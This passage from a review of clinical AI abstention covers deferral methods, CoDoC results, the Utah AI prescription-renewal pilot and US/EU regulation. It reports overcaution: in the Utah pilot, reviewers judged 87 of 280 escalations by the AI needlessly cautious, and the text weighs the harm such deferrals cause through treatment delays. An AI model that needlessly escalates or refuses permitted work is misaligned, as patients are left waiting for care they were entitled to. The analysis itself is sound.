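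Building the coverage into training makes it harder to change later. If a clinic has a network trained for 80% coverage and wants 60%, it can either retrain the network or raise the 0.5 cut-off and use the network at a coverage it was not trained for.

Learning to defer brings the clinician into the training. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced it in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), where their main concern was fairness. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, then treated deferral as one more class. A network that distinguishes between $K$ diagnoses gets $K+1$ outputs, and the system defers when the extra one scores highest. If every error costs 1 and consultation is free, the loss for one training patient is

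$$L = -\log p_y(x) \;-\; \mathbf{1}\{\text{clinician right}\}\,\log p_{\text{defer}}(x).$$

The $p$ values are the probabilities the network gives to its $K+1$ outputs. The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it shrinks as the network gives more probability to the true diagnosis $y$. If the clinician diagnosed this patient correctly, the second term shrinks as the network gives more probability to "defer". Otherwise the second term is zero, and raising the probability of "defer" does not reduce the loss. The two terms compete because the probabilities must add up to 1.

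This competition produces the right rule. Take many patients with the same data $x$, and let $q_k$ be the share who have diagnosis $k$ and $h$ the share whom the clinician gets right. The average loss is lowest when

$$p_k = \frac{q_k}{1+h}, \qquad p_{\text{defer}} = \frac{h}{1+h}.$$

The denominators are equal, so "defer" scores highest exactly when $h$ is larger than the largest $q_k$, which is the model's chance of being right. With two possible diagnoses, the network would give patient A about 0.44 for the likelier diagnosis and 0.38 for "defer", so it would predict. It would give patient B about 0.43 and 0.49, so it would defer.

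Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate is "consistent", meaning that as the training loss approaches its minimum over all patients, the gate's decisions approach the best possible ones. This convergence may be slow. Under a bound that Montreuil and colleagues give for losses of this type, a network whose average loss is $u$ above the minimum can have a team error up to $2\sqrt{u}$ above the best. If $u$ is 0.01, the team error could be 20 percentage points too high, and $u$ has to fall to 0.0001 before the bound reaches two points. The guarantee therefore gives little assurance to a hospital with a few hundred training cases. Montreuil and colleagues also cite evidence that gates of this kind can underfit despite the guarantee.

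To train a gate with this loss, the developer needs a clinician's opinion on every patient and a separate record of the truth, such as a biopsy. Many hospital records contain no evidence of the truth except the clinician's diagnosis. If that diagnosis served as both the opinion and the truth, the clinician would be right about every patient by definition, and the network would learn to defer whenever it had any doubt.

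A hospital doesn't always have to retrain this kind of gate when its workload changes. If the gate's outputs are accurate, $p_{\text{defer}}/(1-p_{\text{defer}})$ gives the clinician's chance of being right. The hospital can subtract a new penalty for deferring from that value, then compare the result with the model's chance of being right. It can't make this adjustment with a gate that returns only "predict" or "defer".

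### CoDoC

Training a gate and a diagnostic model together requires access to the model, which hospitals don't usually have. Manufacturers sell diagnostic software in a locked form, partly because of regulation. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, designed CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow) as a wrapper for locked software, and *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in 2023. CoDoC uses only the confidence score that the software gives each image. The developers set it up as follows:

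1. Run the software on a set of tuning cases, and record for each one the score, the clinician's opinion and the truth.
2. Estimate how the scores are distributed in each of four groups: patients with and without the disease, whom clinicians did and did not call positive.
3. Use these distributions to calculate, at every score, how much better or worse the clinicians do than the software. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the relative importance of sensitivity and specificity.
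4. Defer at the scores where the clinicians do better. The points where the advantage changes sides are the edges of the deferral band.

In step 2, the developers smooth the distributions so that only one pair of cut-offs comes out best. Without smoothing, a tuning set with few cancers can have many pairs that perform equally well, and nothing shows which will work best on new patients. Smoothing made almost no difference when the tuning set was large, but it gave better results on new patients when the set was small.

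CoDoC is a hybrid of the two approaches. Its developers learn the band from clinicians' successes and failures, then freeze it, so the same cut-offs apply to every patient. The band doesn't have to sit where the software is least confident. A band that included 0.85 but not 0.70 would make the better choice for both patient A and patient B, as long as other patients with those scores were like them. But it would treat two patients with the same score alike, even if their photographs came from different cameras.

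#### Breast cancer screening

The main test used mammograms taken between 2012 and 2015 from 25,856 women at two screening centres in England. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. The developers tuned CoDoC on 60,755 other cases, including 1,198 cancers. Two readers normally examine each mammogram in the UK, and a third may arbitrate.

The table gives sensitivity and specificity, in percent, at settings chosen to raise specificity. The US test used a different manufacturer's software and 7,074 examinations from NYU Langone Health.

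| Clinicians who receive the deferred cases | Clinicians alone | Software alone | With CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, first reader | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 64.4 / 96.5 |
| UK, two readers and arbitration | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US, single reader | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | 96.7 / 90.9 |

When CoDoC deferred to the UK's two-reader system, it did slightly better than that system on both measures and reduced readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives at equal cancer detection. At the setting in the table, the reduction is about 20%.

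Other settings involve a larger trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. When the developers set CoDoC to raise sensitivity, it detected 71.0% of cancers, compared with 67.6% for the two-reader system, or about 14 more cancers. Specificity fell from 96.1% to 95.1%, which added about 250 false alarms. The developers describe the lower specificity as "non-inferior", but their test allowed a loss of up to five percentage points. They also say that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than the two-reader system and needed only 15% of that reader's time. In the table, however, its specificity is slightly higher than that of the two-reader system, but its sensitivity is more than three points lower.

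The US improvement looks larger but is based on fewer cancers. The tuning set had only 26 and the test set had about 30, so one more missed cancer in the test set would have lowered sensitivity by about three points.

The developers also tried the British-tested software at a US community screening centre, where its accuracy dropped. The readers there had three-dimensional images, which the software lacked. After the developers tuned the band on 8,783 local cases, CoDoC could raise either sensitivity by 6.9 points or specificity by 3.2 points over the centre's readers, with 55% fewer readings. This supports a central claim for learned gates, that a hospital can adapt the deferral rule to its own patients and clinicians without changing the diagnostic model. The sensitivity gain is uncertain, though, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 13.2 points.

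#### Tuberculosis screening

CoDoC was less useful in tuberculosis screening. The data came from 23,954 people at three centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, who each had a chest X-ray and a laboratory test for tuberculosis. Radiologists and five commercial products separately judged which X-rays were suspicious enough to justify the laboratory test. The developers tuned CoDoC on data from half of these people and tested it on the rest.

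For three of the products, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points without a significant loss of sensitivity, and a radiologist had to read roughly every third or fourth X-ray. It brought no significant improvement for the two most accurate products. To find out why, the developers let CoDoC use up to ten separate deferral bands and tuned it on the test cases themselves, which biases the results in its favour. Even then it gained almost nothing, because these two products were much better than the radiologists and no range of scores contained enough cases where the radiologists did better.

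A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays anyone to read deferred cases. The result applies only to rules based on the score. A gate that used the X-ray itself might still find cases where the radiologist is more likely to be right.

#### Old readings and new readers

All these results come from simulations on past cases. When CoDoC deferred a case, the developers looked up what the clinician had said years earlier, and no clinician ever received a case from it. They therefore had to assume that clinicians read a deferred case as they would any other, although clinicians may behave differently when they know that software has passed them a case. The developers call for prospective studies, and Google DeepMind (2023), whose staff worked on the system, described the medical setting as "hypothetical" when it announced the results.

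A learned gate can also go out of date when staff change. Suppose the 0.97 for patient B reflects the accuracy of an experienced specialist, who then retires and is replaced by someone who would be right 80% of the time. The gate still defers patients like B, so the accuracy of their diagnoses falls from 97% to 80%, although the model would have got 85% right. A fixed threshold set without reference to clinicians avoids this problem only because it never took the specialist's skill into account.

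Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on UK readers whose opinions were not used to tune it. It improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader, with average gains of 5.4 points in sensitivity and 0.9 in specificity. So a band tuned on many readers can work for new colleagues in the same screening programme. A hospital that tunes a gate on three radiologists and then loses one has less reason to expect the gate to keep working.

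### Showing the clinician the AI's answer

When a gate defers to a clinician, it can also pass on the AI's output. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, trained gates with three options: let the AI decide, defer to a radiologist, or defer to a radiologist who also sees the AI's output. They used Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help.

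The AI was 92.0% accurate overall, the radiologists 91.9%, and the radiologists with help 92.3%. The best gate for choosing among these three options reached 97.5% and deferred 38% of cases. A gate that could choose only between the AI and the unaided radiologists reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. If the result holds, the information clinicians are given matters as much as whether they see the case.

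There is reason to doubt that the gain will stay this large. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers combined their answers into one average reader. The gate therefore learned the strengths of that average rather than those of any actual radiologist to whom a hospital could defer a case. The researchers also found gains on two larger datasets, but there they simulated both the AI and the AI-assisted radiologists.

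The gate also did just as well when its only input was which of 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart, the question was about. Adding the image did not improve its accuracy, and in most versions reduced it. After measuring each reader's accuracy, a hospital could write this kind of rule by hand, as a one-page list of who should read for which finding. Every patient with the same question would then be assigned to the same reader.

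The simplest gates did best. A small network that directly estimated whether each reader would be right reached 97.5%, while the best version trained with a formal surrogate loss reached 94.4%. Sun and colleagues call their work the first test of learning to defer on real medical images with human readings, but CoDoC had already done this with many more images and readers.

### Passing the case to another model

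A learned gate can also route cases between models instead of deferring them to a clinician. In *L2D-Clinical*, Kondadadi and Ortega (2026) trained a gate that passes medical text from a small specialised language model to a large general one.

One of their tasks was to identify sentences that report a harmful drug effect. The small model found 88% of these sentences and the large one 95%, but the large model also raised many more false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was much lower, at 0.765 against the small model's 0.911. When the system sent just 7% of the sentences to the large model, it scored 0.928, slightly higher than with a fixed cut-off of 0.95. The large model was less accurate overall but still did better on some sentences, such as hedged remarks that a symptom "may be related" to a drug.

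The gate is a logistic regression with 18 inputs, including the small model's confidence, the length of the text and the presence of phrases like "caused by". Anyone can read its weights, which partly answers the complaint that learned gates are harder to inspect than a threshold. But Kondadadi and Ortega trained it only to predict the small model's mistakes, not whether the large model would do better. It therefore estimates only one side of the comparison between $h(x)$ and $m(x)$, and can send a case to the large model even when the large model is more likely to be wrong.

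On a second task, judging from hospital discharge notes whether a treatment had worked, the system scored 0.980, compared with 0.887 for the small model and 0.967 for the large one. Two other large language models supplied the correct answers, and the researchers kept only the cases on which both agreed. This removed many of the ambiguous notes and may have favoured the large model. The researchers also list as a limitation that a gate trained on today's models will need recalibrating as language models improve, just as it would after a change of staff.

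### A learned "insufficient evidence" class

Developers can also train a model to recognise when the information given isn't enough to decide a case. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Palamadai Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a text model that answers yes, no or "TBD", for insufficient evidence. In one example labelled TBD, the question is whether a manager approved all new projects, given only that the manager approved one. A model trained only on yes-or-no cases has no examples from which to learn the difference between low confidence and missing evidence.

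The non-clinical model learned mainly from public collections of sentence pairs, in which the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. It was right on 82.6% of 44,597 test pairs. But it answered yes or no to 2,872 of the 14,064 pairs that should have received TBD, about one in five, and the average confidence of its wrong yes answers was 74%. A model with a learned TBD class can therefore be confidently wrong about the evidence, just as an ordinary classifier can be about the diagnosis. Palamadai Chandrasekaran keeps adjustable thresholds in addition to the three answers.

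He reports an F1 of 0.825 for the model and 0.495 for a version forced to choose between yes and no. This comparison favours the learned class by design, because the forced version scores zero on every TBD pair. A clinical version would also need people to label patient records as insufficient, and clinicians may disagree about those labels as much as they do about diagnoses.

Deferral may not help such a patient, because if a blood test is missing, the clinician who receives the case has the same incomplete record as the model. Montreuil and colleagues therefore extend the rule so that the system chooses both who handles a case and what extra information that person gets. The system requests information only when the expected reduction in errors justifies the cost. Suppose a blood test would raise the clinician's chance of being right about patient A from 0.60 to 0.90, and that the test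 costs the equivalent of 0.05 errors. Deferral with the test is then worth 0.85, compared with 0.70 for the model's prediction, so the better choice changes from predicting to deferring. Montreuil and colleagues have not tried this on patients, and the system has to choose whether to order the test before anyone knows the result.

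## The case for requiring deferral by law, and the case against

Developers must decide whether a system should abstain at all before they choose between a fixed threshold and a learned gate. Some researchers want the law to require abstention. Their argument is strongest for AI that prescribes drugs, because a wrong prescription can reach the pharmacy before any clinician has seen it.

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for requiring deferral by law. It responds to H.R. 238, a US congressional bill that would allow an AI system to qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs, and to a Utah pilot in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for chronic conditions.

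### From confident mistakes to a legal duty

Premise by premise, the argument is:

1. Models sometimes make wrong predictions with high confidence.
2. When an AI prescribes autonomously, no clinician takes part in the first decision.
3. Only the system's own gate can therefore stop a wrong prescription before it goes out.
4. Companies may not build a reliable gate unless a regulator makes them.
5. So regulators should require one.

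There is good evidence that models can be confidently wrong. Palamadai Chandrasekaran's text model, for example, had an average confidence of 74% in its wrong yes answers. But this also complicates the case for requiring deferral, because a gate that looks only at confidence lets confident mistakes through. LaRocco and colleagues therefore ask for calibrated confidence. Calibration makes the number of mistakes predictable but doesn't remove them. If a calibrated system renews 10,000 prescriptions with 98% confidence in each, about 200 will be wrong, and a 95% cut-off will stop none of them.

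Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research more*, describe "human-on-the-loop" oversight, in which the AI works alone and clinical experts take over the difficult cases. They compare the expert to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. This arrangement depends on the AI identifying the difficult cases, and they think AI is much worse at signalling uncertainty than at passing medical exams.

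In Utah, patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician to review a renewal, so the gate is not the only safeguard. But they have to notice a problem first, and a patient whose kidneys are slowly failing may have no symptoms to report. The premise still holds in a weaker form. Without a physician's review, the gate is the only check on clinical judgement that the system applies to every prescription.

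The claim about companies has the least evidence. Goodman and Morgan say that developers can train AI to be more cautious but may have no incentive to do so without "regulatory sticks". A company that pays a physician to handle each escalated case has a reason to escalate fewer. It also has a reason to avoid lawsuits, and nobody has measured which matters more.

Besides a calibrated gate, LaRocco and colleagues want the system to show the clinician why it is uncertain when it escalates a case. If several treatments are about equally well supported (aleatoric uncertainty), the clinician should see the competing options. If the model was trained on too few similar patients (epistemic uncertainty), the clinician should see the patient's data but no recommendation, since the model has no validated basis for one and the clinician might follow it anyway. They also want the system to keep a traceable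 record of the reasoning behind each decision, so that investigators can work out who was responsible if a patient is harmed.

A system with these features is closer to a heavily supervised decision-support tool than to an autonomous agent. LaRocco and colleagues don't see this as a weakness, since their central claim is that the minimum conditions for safety limit how much autonomy regulators can ethically grant.

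### What prescribers think of the gate

LaRocco and colleagues tested their proposals by surveying 136 US clinicians who can prescribe, three-quarters of them physicians. About two-thirds (67.4%) of the clinicians said they would not permit AI agents to prescribe drugs without a calibrated mechanism for escalating low-confidence cases.

This doesn't mean that two-thirds would permit it with one. A clinician who opposes all AI prescribing could truthfully choose the same answer, and most respondents opposed it. At most about 5% supported new prescriptions by AI without a clinician's sign-off. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions.

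A law that merely required every system to have a gate could make patients less safe, if the clinicians surveyed are right. They rated two AI agents for safety on a five-point scale, comparing each with an agent that never escalates. The agent with a calibrated gate scored 3.71, and the one with an uncalibrated gate scored 2.06, well below the midpoint. The clinicians therefore thought an unreliable gate was worse than no gate, perhaps because people stop checking when they expect the system to escalate.

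The respondents did not agree on who should set the threshold. Regulators, independent clinical boards and similar bodies were chosen in 59.5% of the answers, and AI companies in 5.3%. Most respondents worked in a single university-associated hospital system, and the researchers expect that people with negative views were somewhat more likely to answer. The survey also asked for opinions about imagined systems, so it can't show whether patients would be safer.

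### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a version of mandatory deferral. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) can waive some state rules for companies that want to test AI, and it signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to Mello's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The AI is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

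The Utah Department of Commerce explained the escalation rules in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board. The AI must pass to a physician any case that falls outside established guidelines, is clinically complex or involves conflicting information. Medical Economics (2026) also lists concerning symptoms and possible drug interactions. These triggers depend on the patient's situation, not on a cut-off for the model's confidence, so they are closer to the written rules of Gárate and colleagues than to the calibrated threshold in *The Clinician's Veto*.

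Physicians are meant to withdraw from the process in three phases. The numbers of patients come from Healthesystems.

- Phase one, the first 250 patients: a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- Phase two, the next 1,000 patients: physicians review every renewal soon after the AI has issued it.
- Phase three: physicians review a random sample.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a different account of phase two, in which the company samples only 10% of cases. If that is correct, reviewers would never see nine out of ten wrong renewals.

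Seven months after its launch, the pilot was still in phase one, in which a physician reviews every renewal. LaRocco and colleagues write that the pilot allows AI to prescribe without clinician oversight, which would be an overstatement even in phase three. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The department will need a different answer in phase three, when the pilot will rely mostly on its escalation rules.

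The results from the first five months give some idea of how well those rules perform. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as a need for new laboratory tests. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages work out like this:

| | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
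|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| AI escalated | 280 | 193 | 87 (judged the escalation overly cautious) |

The 87 are needless deferrals, and the 65 are the closest cases in the data to missed ones. A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals and usually agreed with the AI, so at least one physician approved 97% of the renewals it recommended. But this second review could only raise the approval rate from the original 91%, because it covered only the renewals that the first physician had questioned. It could not catch renewals that the first physician had wrongly approved. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

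After the results came out, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Looser rules would remove some of the 87 needless deferrals but probably add to the 65 questionable renewals. Very few clinicians in the survey by LaRocco and colleagues wanted an AI company to make that choice, although Utah can still modify or cancel the pilot.

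The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers did find weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the system.

Escalation rules also depend on the information the system has. If a patient forgets to mention a drug, a rule about drug interactions can't detect an interaction with it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether renewals should require access to the patient's existing health record, and compares the information available in the pilot with what prescribers ordinarily have when they renew a drug.

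Utah has since approved a second pilot, with Legion Health, that uses the same approach for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce says the AI must immediately escalate patients who show signs of suicidality, mania or severe side effects.

### Override, review and abstention

People who call for "human oversight" of medical AI may have any of three duties in mind:

- **Override:** a clinician must be able to reject or reverse an output.
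- **Review:** a clinician must check every output.
- **Abstention:** the system must itself withhold an output in some cases.

The power to override a system doesn't help a patient if no clinician looks at the incorrect prescription renewal. Reviewing every output would help, but it takes up the time the system was supposed to save clinicians. Having the system abstain when it is uncertain saves most of that time, but clinicians still don't see the mistakes it makes with confidence. A law can require override, full review or abstention without requiring the other two.

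#### United States

In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
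4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not primarily rely on it.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these criteria. This non-binding guidance, published on 29 January 2026, replaced a version from 6 January. Software that grades retinal photographs is always a device under the first criterion, and software that makes recommendations to patients is a device under the third. The agency also holds that software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice and automation bias increases under time pressure. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* criticises the agency for supporting this with a single aeronautics paper from 2004.

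The most important change in January concerned software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. Under the 2022 guidance, such software was a device. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that this software still fails the third criterion, so the agency could later enforce the requirements.

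The law firm Covington notes that FDA doesn't define when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". This gap matters for abstention because a model may well be uncertain whether one antibiotic is suitable or two. A developer can list both drugs, and then has no legal reason to make the software withhold anything. The agency also recommends that the output mention missing, corrupted or unexpected data. The professional would then see the recommendation along with the reasons to doubt it, whereas LaRocco and colleagues would hide the recommendation if the model had too little data on similar patients.

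So the guidance imposes no general duty to abstain. It also doesn't require review of every output, since the fourth criterion requires only that the professional be able to check the basis for a recommendation. The agency can still examine how a particular device abstains before authorising it. LaRocco and colleagues conclude that autonomous prescribing agents count as devices, and report that the agency has not cleared any. Utah can waive its own licensing rules but not federal device law, and Covington notes that the agency has not yet explained how it will regulate AI-generated prescription renewals.

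A federal rule finalised in 2023 requires developers of certified health-record software to disclose 31 facts about AI tools, including how they validated the tools and which uses they advise against. In January 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed to drop this requirement. Craige opposes the change in The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, arguing that hospitals need the information to compare products. Even if the rule stays, hospitals will learn only how a tool performed overall, not whether to trust it for a particular patient.

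#### European Union

The EU's AI Act treats a medical device with AI as high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale, as it does for most diagnostic software. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can do so effectively. They must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain uses of remote biometric identification, and has no equivalent requirement for medicine.

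Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve resilience through backup or fail-safe plans. Abstaining when the input looks abnormal could count as such a plan, but the Act leaves the choice to the provider.

Manufacturers must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which requires them to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The same independent body assesses compliance with both this regulation and the AI Act, and it could reasonably ask why a risky device never abstains. The Digital Omnibus of 2026 delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Articles 14 and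 15 would not directly apply to them.

| | Override | Review of every output | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance, for software outside the device rules | Yes, the professional decides | No | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Yes | No | No |
| Utah pilot, phase one | Yes | Yes, before the renewal goes out | Yes, by written rule |
| Utah pilot, phase three | Only for cases that a physician sees | No | Yes, by written rule |
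| Proposal by LaRocco and colleagues | For escalated cases | No | Yes, at low confidence |

### Who is to blame for a deferred case

The clinicians in the survey by LaRocco and colleagues worried most about liability. If an AI defers the cases that are hardest for it, the clinician receives all of them and may become legally responsible for them. One respondent wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated."

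Part of the survey tested how deferral affects blame. Respondents read about four cases in which an AI issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. In two, the AI did not escalate. In the other two, it told a clinician how confident it was, and the clinician agreed with the prescription and documented why. Respondents then rated how responsible each of five parties was, from 0 to 5.

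On average, participants held the organisations (the developer, the regulator and the health system) more responsible than the clinician and the patient in all four cases. The gap was smaller when the AI had reported low confidence and the clinician had gone ahead. Clinicians also received 0.16 points more blame in that case than when the AI had reported high confidence. LaRocco and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians will accept more responsibility if they get a real chance to exercise judgement. But a developer could also use the finding to defend itself in court, by pointing out that the clinician signed off on a case the AI had flagged as low-confidence. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test what happens when clinicians are short of time.

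Their remedy is to divide responsibility by the type of uncertainty. If the treatment options were about equally good, the clinician who made the final choice would be responsible for it. If the model had too little training data on similar patients, the developer would be responsible. This is fair in principle, but the developer's own software would classify the uncertainty, and the developer would benefit whenever the cause was given as closely matched treatments. A law like this would need an independent party to check the classifications.

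Clinicians would not obviously be better off without escalation, because they could be blamed for prescriptions they never saw. This is one reason LaRocco and colleagues want a gate. The liability objection is therefore an argument against a deferral law that lacks liability provisions, more than against deferral itself. Utah's agreement with Legion Health at least makes clear that the state has not waived any legal remedies for patients who are harmed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

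### The cost of waiting

Deferred patients have to wait for a clinician, and some will go without treatment in the meantime. Medical Economics quotes a warning about people who run out of blood pressure pills, can't get an appointment for three weeks and skip doses, which raises their risk of a stroke or heart attack. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. His company sells a solution to this problem, but the harm is real even if it is much smaller than he says.

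The harm from delay that a deferral law would add depends on how many deferrals are needless and how long they take. In Utah's pilot, reviewers considered 31% of escalations too cautious. A renewal that reaches a physician the same afternoon does little harm, but one that leads to a three-week wait may do more harm than the error the deferral was meant to prevent. The state has said it lacks robust evidence on the pilot's benefits so far, so it cannot yet weigh the harm of delay against the harm of error.

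A law that limited only selective risk could make the problem worse, because a company could comply by deferring nearly everyone. To keep the system useful, the law would also need to limit needless deferrals or waiting times.

Deferral also adds risk because the AI has to hand the case over to a doctor. Goodman and Morgan describe handovers between clinicians as among the most dangerous moments in health care, and say researchers don't yet know how an AI should present a case to a doctor. An important detail might be missing from a bullet-point summary or hard to find in a long one.

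### Writing one technique into law

A law requiring a calibrated confidence threshold would exclude some good systems, such as Gárate and colleagues' antibiotic software, which abstains by written rule instead.

The conflict with learned gates is more serious. LaRocco and colleagues say that an autonomous AI must abstain when its confidence is low. If the law set that threshold at 80%, the system would have to defer patient A from the previous section, even though the model was more likely than the clinician to be right. A mandatory threshold could also have added errors in CoDoC's tuberculosis test, where the two most accurate products did much better than the radiologists.

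Supporters of a mandate can answer that the law need not name a method. It could set limits on missed and needless deferrals, and let developers meet them with a threshold, a learned gate or written rules. The FDA guidance offers a precedent, since it lets companies use alternative approaches that satisfy the statute. Such rules are harder to enforce, because a regulator has to examine evidence of how the system performs instead of checking that a feature exists. But that check would be of little use anyway, given how badly clinicians in the survey rated an uncalibrated gate.

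A legal duty to abstain would also need to specify when it applies. The argument that no clinician is present applies to an AI that renews prescriptions on its own, but it is much weaker for software that shows a list of treatments to a doctor who would make the decision anyway.

### Paragon's voluntary alternative

Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* proposes to address the same risk without a mandate. Its author, Kev Coleman, is concerned with devices that do well in testing but fail on patients whose images differ from the training data. He cites a study of 903 AI devices authorised in the US, which found that manufacturers had reported clinical performance studies for only about half.

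Coleman objects to three existing remedies. Independent certification is expensive, so rural hospitals may not be able to afford it, and it describes a device at only one point in time. An assessment of the training data can show that it includes enough people of each age, sex and race, but two patients in the same group may have very different scans. Asking physicians to read a description of the training data before each use assumes that they will, but many don't read drug labels.

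His alternative is Digital Similarity Analysis, which would work as follows:

1. The hospital securely uploads a patient's image before using the diagnostic device on it.
2. Software run by the manufacturer or a separate vendor compares the image with those used to train and test the device. The manufacturer keeps its data confidential.
3. The software combines several measures into one score, including how similar the image is to each collection as a whole and to the closest single test image. Similarity to the test images counts for more, because the manufacturer used them to check the device's performance.
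4. If the image is an outlier, the physician can decide not to use the device, can ask for additional validation of its output, or can use it and trust the result less.

This check is useful because it applies to the individual patient and would pick up differences caused by the scanner or the technician as well as by the patient's body. Paragon Health Institute expects manufacturers to offer it voluntarily because it would make hospitals more confident about buying their devices.

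Nobody has built or tested Coleman's proposal yet. Coleman acknowledges that an outlier image doesn't mean the device will fail, and that researchers still have to establish how dissimilar an image must be to justify a warning. COMPOSER's similar check for unfamiliar patients goes further by returning "indeterminate", whereas Coleman would still let the physician run the device and see its answer. Telling a physician to trust a result less may have little effect if automation bias is as strong as FDA and *The Clinician's Veto* suggest.

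A similarity check also can't detect mistakes on ordinary-looking images. A typical mammogram with a small tumour would pass the check even if the device was about to miss the tumour, so a hospital would still need a gate based on the device's confidence or its past errors.

If the check were voluntary, a manufacturer with a large and varied dataset would have good reason to offer it, because few of its customers' patients would be outliers. A manufacturer with a narrow dataset would have less reason, because the check would show customers how often its device is unsuitable. The patients who most need the warning could therefore be the least likely to get it. Goodman and Morgan's argument for regulation applies most directly to this problem.

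Paragon Health Institute also says that the tool would not need FDA approval, since it evaluates a device's suitability and makes no diagnosis. This may be wrong, because FDA treats software that analyses a medical image for a medical purpose as a device, and the tool's purpose is to decide whether a patient should receive an AI diagnosis. If FDA classed the tool as a device, the voluntary alternative would itself require regulatory review.

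## Which method finds the errors better

If a law limited missed and needless deferrals without naming a method, developers would still have to choose between a threshold and a gate. Theory doesn't settle the choice, because the case for a threshold depends on accurate probabilities and the case for a gate depends on training that works. Few researchers have compared the two on medical data, and two of the most detailed comparisons gave opposite results.

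### Seven methods on glaucoma photographs

Glaucoma gradually destroys nerve fibres in the eye, and a model can be used to look for it in photographs of the retina. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned gates with five uncertainty scores on this task. The study used 101,442 photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, and kept a tenth of all the photographs for testing. All seven methods used the same type of neural network.

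Each uncertainty method applies a fixed threshold to a different score. The one-stage gate is an extra "defer" output trained together with the diagnosis. The two-stage gate is a small separate network that takes as input the outputs of an ensemble, a group of networks trained from different random starts. The table shows how well each method diagnosed the test photographs before deferring any.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty score or deferral | Glaucoma detected | Healthy eyes cleared |
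|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | How close the predicted probability is to 50% | 53.2% | 93.8% |
| Ensemble | Disagreement among ten networks | 49.4% | 97.6% |
| SWAG | Disagreement among ten networks sampled around the path of one training run | 70.5% | 84.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Disagreement among ten runs with random parts of the network switched off | 64.6% | 88.5% |
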